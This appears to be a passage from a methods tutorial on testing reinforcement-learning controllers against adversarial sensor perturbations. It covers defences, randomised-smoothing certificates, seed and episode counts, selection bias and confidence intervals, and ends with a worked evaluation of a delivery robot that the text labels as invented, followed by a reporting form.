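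Time-discounted regularisation protected about as well as SA-PPO on most tasks. When the attacker wanted an arm to close a window, the best of six attacks scored 4505 on the attacker's reward against an undefended arm, 4270 against an ATLA arm, 485 against an SA-PPO arm and 482 against an arm with time-discounted regularisation. ATLA did badly because its adversary had trained to reduce the arm's return, which is a different goal from making it close a window. A test should therefore give the attacker a different goal from the one the developers trained against.

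The drawer-closing attack is an important exception. SA-PPO held the attacker's reward to 4, but the time-discounted version let it reach 4860, which is no better than having no defence. Yamabe and colleagues point out that SA-PPO's protection came with much worse performance on the arm's original task.

The weaker penalty late in an episode also suggests training an attacker that interferes only in the second half and testing the policy against it. The policy doesn't receive the time as an input, so it should remain steady in situations that also occur early on, but it could be weak in situations that arise only near the end of a task.

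### A guaranteed floor on the return

None of these defences comes with a guarantee that the worst case is acceptable. A certificate does. It is a proof that the expected return will stay above some floor L under every attack within the budget. Together with the best attack found, it brackets the true worst case:

L ≤ W ≤ A.

If A is 2300 and L is 2000, the tester knows W fairly well. If L is only 100, the agent may be robust or the attack may be weak, and the tester needs a better attack or a tighter proof to find out which.

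The main method for whole episodes is randomised smoothing, which Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, explain and try to improve. The agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it acts. The tester runs many noisy episodes without an attacker and estimates the probability p that the return reaches some level C. An attacker can shift the noisy observations, but if the shift is small compared with σ, the shifted observations look much like ones the noise would have produced anyway. Under attack, the probability of reaching C is therefore at least

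Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and τ is the L2 length of all the attacker's changes over the whole episode. Applying this to many levels of C and adding up the results gives a floor on the expected return.

Suppose a walker earns at least 3000 in every one of 1000 noisy episodes, and its return is never negative. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence lowers p from 100% to 95.7%. If we use only the level C = 3000, the floor is about 2870 with no attacker, 2290 when τ = σ, 1170 when τ = 2σ and 300 when τ = 3σ. With 10,000 such episodes, the floor at τ = 2σ would rise to about 1750. So a low floor can come from too few episodes as well as from a fragile agent.

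A tester with limited access can do this calculation by adding noise to the observations and recording the returns, without needing parameters or gradients. However, the guarantee covers the agent with the added noise, not the original agent. Developers would therefore have to keep adding the noise when the robot is in use, and the attack that supplies A has to target the noisy agent too.

Wang and colleagues report that an agent's certified return is far below what it earns without noise, and that it drops rapidly to zero as the attacker's budget grows. Their training method, CAMP, widens the margin between the agent's best and second-best actions and achieves up to twice the certified return of earlier methods. CAMP works only for agents with a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that outputs torques.

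*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends certificates to users who give bad episodes more weight than an average would. In tests on a moon landing, a balancing pole and a machine-replacement problem, training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified floor, but too much caution lowered it again. The proof assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation, so anyone relying on such a certificate needs to check that this matches the threat model.

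The budgets in certificates and attacks are also hard to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues let their attacker change each of the walker's 17 readings by 0.05 at every step. Over 1000 steps, the total L2 length of these changes can reach 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5. Guaranteeing even the 1170 in the example above would require a σ of about 3.3, 65 times the change the attacker makes to any one reading. A walker could hardly stay upright with that much noise. So much noise is needed because the certificate also covers attackers who use the whole budget in a single step. For walking robots at the usual budgets, the certified floor would probably be close to zero, so the result of the strongest attack found would be the only informative figure.

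## How many runs are needed, with a complete worked evaluation

The return under the strongest attack is an estimate that would change if the tester repeated the work. New episodes would start from other positions, retraining the agent from another random seed would give a different policy, and retraining the attacker would give a different attack.

### Three sources of variation

Suppose a tester trains n agents in the same way, trains k attackers against each, runs m episodes with each attacker and averages all the returns. The variance of that average is

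σ²(agents)/n + σ²(attackers)/(n·k) + σ²(episodes)/(n·k·m).

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses a formula of this kind to separate the variation due to training seeds, test maps and repeated evaluations. Running more episodes shrinks only the last term. For example, suppose returns have a standard deviation of 400 points between agents and 1000 between episodes, ignoring differences between attackers. Testing one agent for 50 episodes gives a standard error of 424 points. Increasing this to 5000 episodes lowers the error only to 400, while testing ten agents for 50 episodes each lowers it to 134.

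The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. If a company sells one trained policy, testing that policy over enough episodes will show how it performs under a given attack. A claim that a training method produces robust agents requires several training runs, because each trained agent is a single observation.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment in which ten agents learned to run on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different seeds. The researchers split the agents into two groups of five, and a t-test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). That p-value is probably too small, because the test used returns from all of training, and points on one training curve aren't independent.

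Worst-case results can vary more between agents than averages do. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports results for three agents trained with the same method. Their average success rates under attack were 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but the success rates in each agent's worst test condition were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2021 by reporting the median of their 21 agents. They ranked the agents by their lowest return under random noise and three gradient attacks, then trained adversaries against the median agent only. This avoids reporting a lucky agent, but the published figures don't show how much the 21 agents differed. The median agent under the first four attacks may not be the median under the trained adversaries, which were often the strongest attack.

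Andam and colleagues instead tried many training settings and reported the agent that did best under attack. That shows what a method can achieve with careful tuning, but a typical agent trained with it would probably do worse.

### How many agents to train

The number depends on how much agents vary and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to calculate it. For two methods trained on the same set of seeds, Reveron-Fonseca uses

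n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference between paired agents and δ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Reveron-Fonseca's small grid world, a difference of 20 percentage points in success needed 3 pairs of agents, 10 points needed 11, and 5 points needed 43. Evaluating each agent three more times lowered the 43 only to 36.

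*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that using the same seeds for both methods helps only if their results tend to rise and fall together. In attack tests, starting both agents from the same positions is also worthwhile, because some positions are harder for any agent.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds in *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks, and found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. But ten isn't always enough. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), several kinds of 95% confidence interval based on ten runs missed the true mean, and accurate bootstrap intervals needed about 20 runs.

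### A comparison on Walker2D

The 2021 results for the simulated walker show how little 50 episodes can settle. Under the most damaging attack found for each, the SA-PPO agent had a return of 2908 ± 1136, and the ATLA agent with memory and a smoothness penalty had 3239 ± 894. The figures after the ± are standard deviations over 50 episodes, so the standard error of the difference is

√(1136²/50 + 894²/50) ≈ 204.

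The difference is 331 points, with a 95% interval from about −70 to 732, so these results don't establish which agent is more robust. If the true difference were 331 points, the tester would need about 150 episodes per agent for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Even then, the result would apply only to those two agents, and retraining could easily change it. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, new agents trained with SA-PPO's smoothness penalty fell to 401 on the same task with the same ε. The gap of about 2500 points doesn't come from retraining alone, because that test also used a newer version of the simulator, far more attackers and a different kind of average. But the gap is so much larger than 331 that the 2021 ranking can't be treated as a fact about the two methods.

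### Why the lowest of many results is too low

Both walker results are also the lowest of many, since each comes from the most damaging of more than a hundred attackers.

Suppose 100 attackers are equally strong and each leaves the agent with an expected return of 2908. Each attacker's mean return, measured over 50 episodes, has a standard error of about 160. The lowest of the 100 means will on average be about 400 points (2.5 standard errors) below the true value. A tester who reports the lowest mean would therefore report a return of about 2500, although no attacker can reliably achieve that.

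*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) studies the same problem for the highest of several scores. Its figures for normally distributed noise imply a bias of 1.2 standard errors with 5 candidates, 1.5 with 10 and 2.2 with 50. The bias is smaller when attackers differ in strength, as real ones do, because weak attackers have little chance of producing the lowest mean.

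The remedy is to pick the strongest attacker, discard the episodes used to pick it, and run it again on new ones. The mean over the new episodes is an unbiased estimate of that attacker's performance. The tester may have picked an attacker that isn't quite the strongest, but this error is usually much smaller than the bias from reusing the old episodes. In one of Viakhirev and colleagues' tests, eight versions of a language model each answered eight questions. The highest score overstated the best version's true accuracy by 18.9 percentage points, while the true accuracy of the version with that score was on average only 2.5 points below the best.

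If a tester cannot run new episodes, they can widen the interval to allow for the selection, as in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). That method makes a smaller correction when few candidates come close to winning.

A weak search for attacks causes the opposite error by leaving the reported return above the true worst case. The two errors don't reliably cancel, and a tester who skips the rerun can't tell which is larger.

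Attackers also need separate training for each agent. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* trained 432 PA-AD attackers against each of six defences, and the settings that produced the strongest 5% hardly overlapped from one defence to another. Reusing the settings that worked best against one agent could therefore make another agent look more robust than it is.

### Confidence intervals for returns

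The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To get an interval for a training method, the tester randomly draws as many agents as were tested, with replacement. The tester then draws episodes from each chosen agent in the same way and calculates the mean return. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of these means form the interval. Resampling only the episodes would leave out the differences between agents.

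Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend a version for sets of tasks that resamples runs separately within each task. On 26 Atari games, it was reliable with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three. It works less well for a single task. With five agents there are only 126 different samples to draw, so a t-interval is a better choice:

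mean ± 2.78 · s/√5,

where s is the standard deviation of the five agents' mean returns. This assumes that agents' returns are roughly normally distributed, which five values can't confirm.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It varies less than the median, and one extreme run can't dominate it. It suits comparisons across many tasks, but it can hide the failures a robustness test is meant to find. If an attack makes a robot fall in 20% of episodes, the IQM over episodes leaves out every fall. Testers who use it should also report the mean of the worst 10% of episodes.

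### Confidence intervals for success rates

For k successes in n trials, the Wilson interval works well even when n is small. With p = k/n and z = 1.96, its ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists intervals for ten trials. Seven successes give an interval of 40% to 89%, and ten give 72% to 100%. The real-robot attack by Fan and colleagues forced the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, which gives an interval of 69% to 97%.

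Detecting modest differences in success rate takes many trials. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 trials per policy. A graded score, such as the share of the task completed, can reduce that number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a difference that required 80 pass-or-fail trials to detect, but only 18 with a graded score.

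These formulas assume independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that successive camera frames or actions in one episode don't count as extra trials. Separate episodes may not be independent either, since ten runs on one battery charge, for example, may all share the same fault.

### An invented evaluation: the set-up

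The robot, the attacks and all the numbers in this example are invented.

A company trains a controller for a wheeled delivery robot. In a simulated warehouse, the robot has 40 seconds to drive 50 metres and makes ten decisions a second. It earns 10 points per metre, so the maximum return is 500. A collision ends the episode. The safety cost is the number of steps on which the robot comes within 30 centimetres of an obstacle. The controller receives 20 numbers: 16 lidar distances, speed, turning rate, and the distance and direction to the goal.

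The company claims that its training method produces agents that withstand false readings. An outside tester gets five agents, each trained from a different seed, with none discarded. Before any attack, the tester sets a pass mark of 350 points, or 35 metres. The method passes at a given budget if the whole 95% interval for its return under attack is above 350, and fails if the whole interval is below. Otherwise the result is unresolved.

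There are two threat models. In both, the attacker can read and change all 20 readings at every step, by up to 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 standard deviations:

- **Recordings only.** The attacker has 20 logged episodes from each agent, and no simulator or queries.
- **100,000 queries.** Each attacker can use a matching simulator with rewards and query the agent 100,000 times in training, enough for 250 full episodes.

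The query limit rules out SimBA. At 400 queries per step, SimBA would reach the limit after 250 steps, before the end of a single 400-step episode.

With recordings, the tester trains imitators and uses them to run the action-difference attack, Robust Sarsa and a "clearance" attack. The clearance attack predicts the next lidar readings and searches for the false observation that would make the imitator steer closest to an obstacle. With queries, the tester runs a learned adversary (a simplified SEBA without its discriminator and world model) and a search over constant offsets, which resemble the errors of a badly calibrated sensor.

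Each type of attack gets five attackers, with different seeds and settings. The number of attacked episodes per threat model is

5 agents × 3 budgets × 3 types of attack × 5 attackers × 50 episodes = 11,250.

For each agent and budget, the tester picks the attacker with the lowest mean return and runs it for 200 new episodes from starting positions that no attacker trained on. This adds 3,000 episodes per threat model. The tester also runs each agent for 200 episodes without an attack and 200 at each budget with +ε or −ε added at random to each reading.

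### The results

The table gives means over the five agents. "Strongest attacker" refers to the one picked for each agent, measured on new episodes. The last three columns also use those episodes.

| Condition | ε | Return, median attacker | Return, strongest attacker (95% interval) | Crashes | Safety cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | – | 461 (449–473) | 1% | 0.4 | – |
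| Random noise | 0.05 | – | 457 (445–469) | 1% | 0.6 | – |
| Random noise | 0.10 | – | 447 (433–461) | 2% | 1.1 | – |
| Random noise | 0.20 | – | 411 (387–435) | 6% | 3.2 | – |
| Recordings, no queries | 0.05 | 452 | 440 (422–458) | 3% | 1.5 | Pass |
| Recordings, no queries | 0.10 | 426 | 387 (346–428) | 11% | 5.8 | Unresolved |
| Recordings, no queries | 0.20 | 361 | 287 (207–367) | 34% | 17.9 | Unresolved |
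| 100,000 queries | 0.05 | 414 | 363 (306–420) | 17% | 6.3 | Unresolved |
| 100,000 queries | 0.10 | 322 | 230 (129–331) | 48% | 21.4 | Fail |
| 100,000 queries | 0.20 | 209 | 102 (31–173) | 83% | 14.9 | Fail |

The safety cost falls at the largest query budget because most episodes end early in a crash. The measured cost also isn't a worst case, because the tester selected attackers by return. To support a claim about safety, the tester would need to train and select attackers to cause violations.

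The median attacker matters because a real attacker may not be able to find the strongest one. Someone with only recordings can't test 15 attackers on the agent to see which works best. Someone with 100,000 queries has enough to train only one attacker.

### A check that failed

The last row of the table is a corrected result. In the first round, the strongest attackers with queries reduced the return to 230 at ε = 0.10 but only to 254 at ε = 0.20, and all five agents had a higher return at the larger budget. A larger budget can't raise the true worst-case return, and chance was an unlikely explanation with 1,000 new episodes at each budget, so the attacks at ε = 0.20 had probably missed the worst case. The comparison with noise hadn't revealed this problem because 254 was still far below the return of 411 under noise.

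The training curves suggested a cause. The learned adversary's output is multiplied by ε, so the same learning rate caused larger swings at the largest budget, and training never settled. Reusing the attackers from ε = 0.10 would have lowered the return only to about 230.

The tester trained five more learned adversaries per agent with a quarter of the learning rate and the same limit of 100,000 queries. On new episodes, the strongest attackers now left the agents with a return of 102. To keep the effort equal across budgets, the tester also trained five more per agent at each of the smaller budgets, but none beat the attackers already chosen.

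The repair took 3,750 more episodes to compare the attackers and 1,000 more to rerun the new winners. The whole evaluation used 37,250 episodes, or up to 17 days of driving in real time, which is practical only in a simulator. Training the 300 attackers that used queries took 30 million queries, 100,000 for each attacker. Finding the strongest attacker in this threat model therefore took 2 million queries for each agent and budget.

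### What the data support

The result with queries at ε = 0.05 shows why the number of agents matters. The five agents' returns were 391, 342, 418, 366 and 298. Their mean is 363 and their standard deviation is 46, which gives an interval of 363 ± 57.

If the tester had treated the 1,000 episodes as independent, the interval would have been about 363 ± 9, and the method would have passed. Even unlimited episodes per agent would narrow the interval calculated across agents only to about ± 56. Returns vary by about 140 points between episodes of one agent, so with 200 episodes each, chance differences between episodes account for only about 5% of the variance between agents. If the true mean is 363, showing that it is above 350 would take about a hundred agents. With recordings at ε = 0.10, where the mean is further from the pass mark and agents vary less, about nine would probably be enough.

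For a customer who buys one particular agent, 200 episodes are much more informative, giving an interval of about ±19. Judged individually, the agents at 391 and 418 pass, the one at 298 fails, and the other two are unresolved.

Using new episodes also made a difference. The mean at this budget was 341, below the pass mark, in the 50-episode runs used to pick the attackers, and 363 in the rerun.

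Each of the six verdicts uses a 95% interval, so there is up to a 30% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. Widening the intervals to reduce that maximum to 5% leaves the pass and the failure at ε = 0.20 unchanged, but the failure at ε = 0.10 becomes unresolved.

The tester can therefore conclude that the method fails against the strongest of these query-based attackers at ε = 0.20, and probably at 0.10. When attackers had only recordings and ε was 0.05, the method withstood every attack tried. A better attack could overturn that pass but not the failures. Five attackers of each type is a small number to try, and in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, random searches over 7 to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than a full search over 432.

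### A reporting form

| Field | What to enter | Entry for the invented robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One agent or a training method; pass mark and when it was set | Training method; return of 350, set before the attacks |
| Agents | Number trained, how chosen, number discarded | 5 seeds, none discarded |
| Environment | Task, version, maximum return, starting positions held back | Simulated warehouse, version 1.0; maximum 500; new positions for all reruns |
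| Attacker's access | What the attacker can read, change and query | Reads and changes all 20 readings at every step; recordings only, or a simulator and 100,000 queries |
| Budget | Values of ε, units, how the limit applies | 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 standard deviations, for each reading separately |
| Attacks | Types, attackers per type, settings tried | 3 types per threat model, 5 attackers each; 5 more learned adversaries per agent and budget after the repair |
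| Attacker's effort | Data and queries for one attacker and for all attempts | 20 episodes per agent and no queries; or 100,000 queries per attacker, 30 million in total |
| Episodes | Number used to pick attackers, number of new ones, number without a valid result | 50 per attacker; 200 new ones per agent and budget; none invalid |
| Baselines | Results without an attack and with noise of the same size | 461 without an attack; 457, 447 and 411 with noise |
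| Attacked result | Strongest attacker on new episodes, interval across agents, median attacker | Queries, ε = 0.05: 363 (306–420); median attacker 414 |
| Individual agents | Each agent's own result | Queries, ε = 0.05: 391, 342, 418, 366, 298 |
| Safety | Violations, crashes, whether attackers were picked to cause them | Queries, ε = 0.05: 6.3 violations per episode, 17% crashes; attackers picked by return only |
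| Checks | Checks run, failures and repairs | Return rose from 230 to 254 at the largest query budget; new attackers lowered it to 102 |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or unresolved for each threat model and budget | Recordings: pass, unresolved, unresolved. Queries: unresolved, fail (unresolved after allowing for six verdicts), fail |
| Not tested | Attacks, channels and conditions left out | White-box attacks, changes to motor commands, attacks aimed at safety violations, the real robot |
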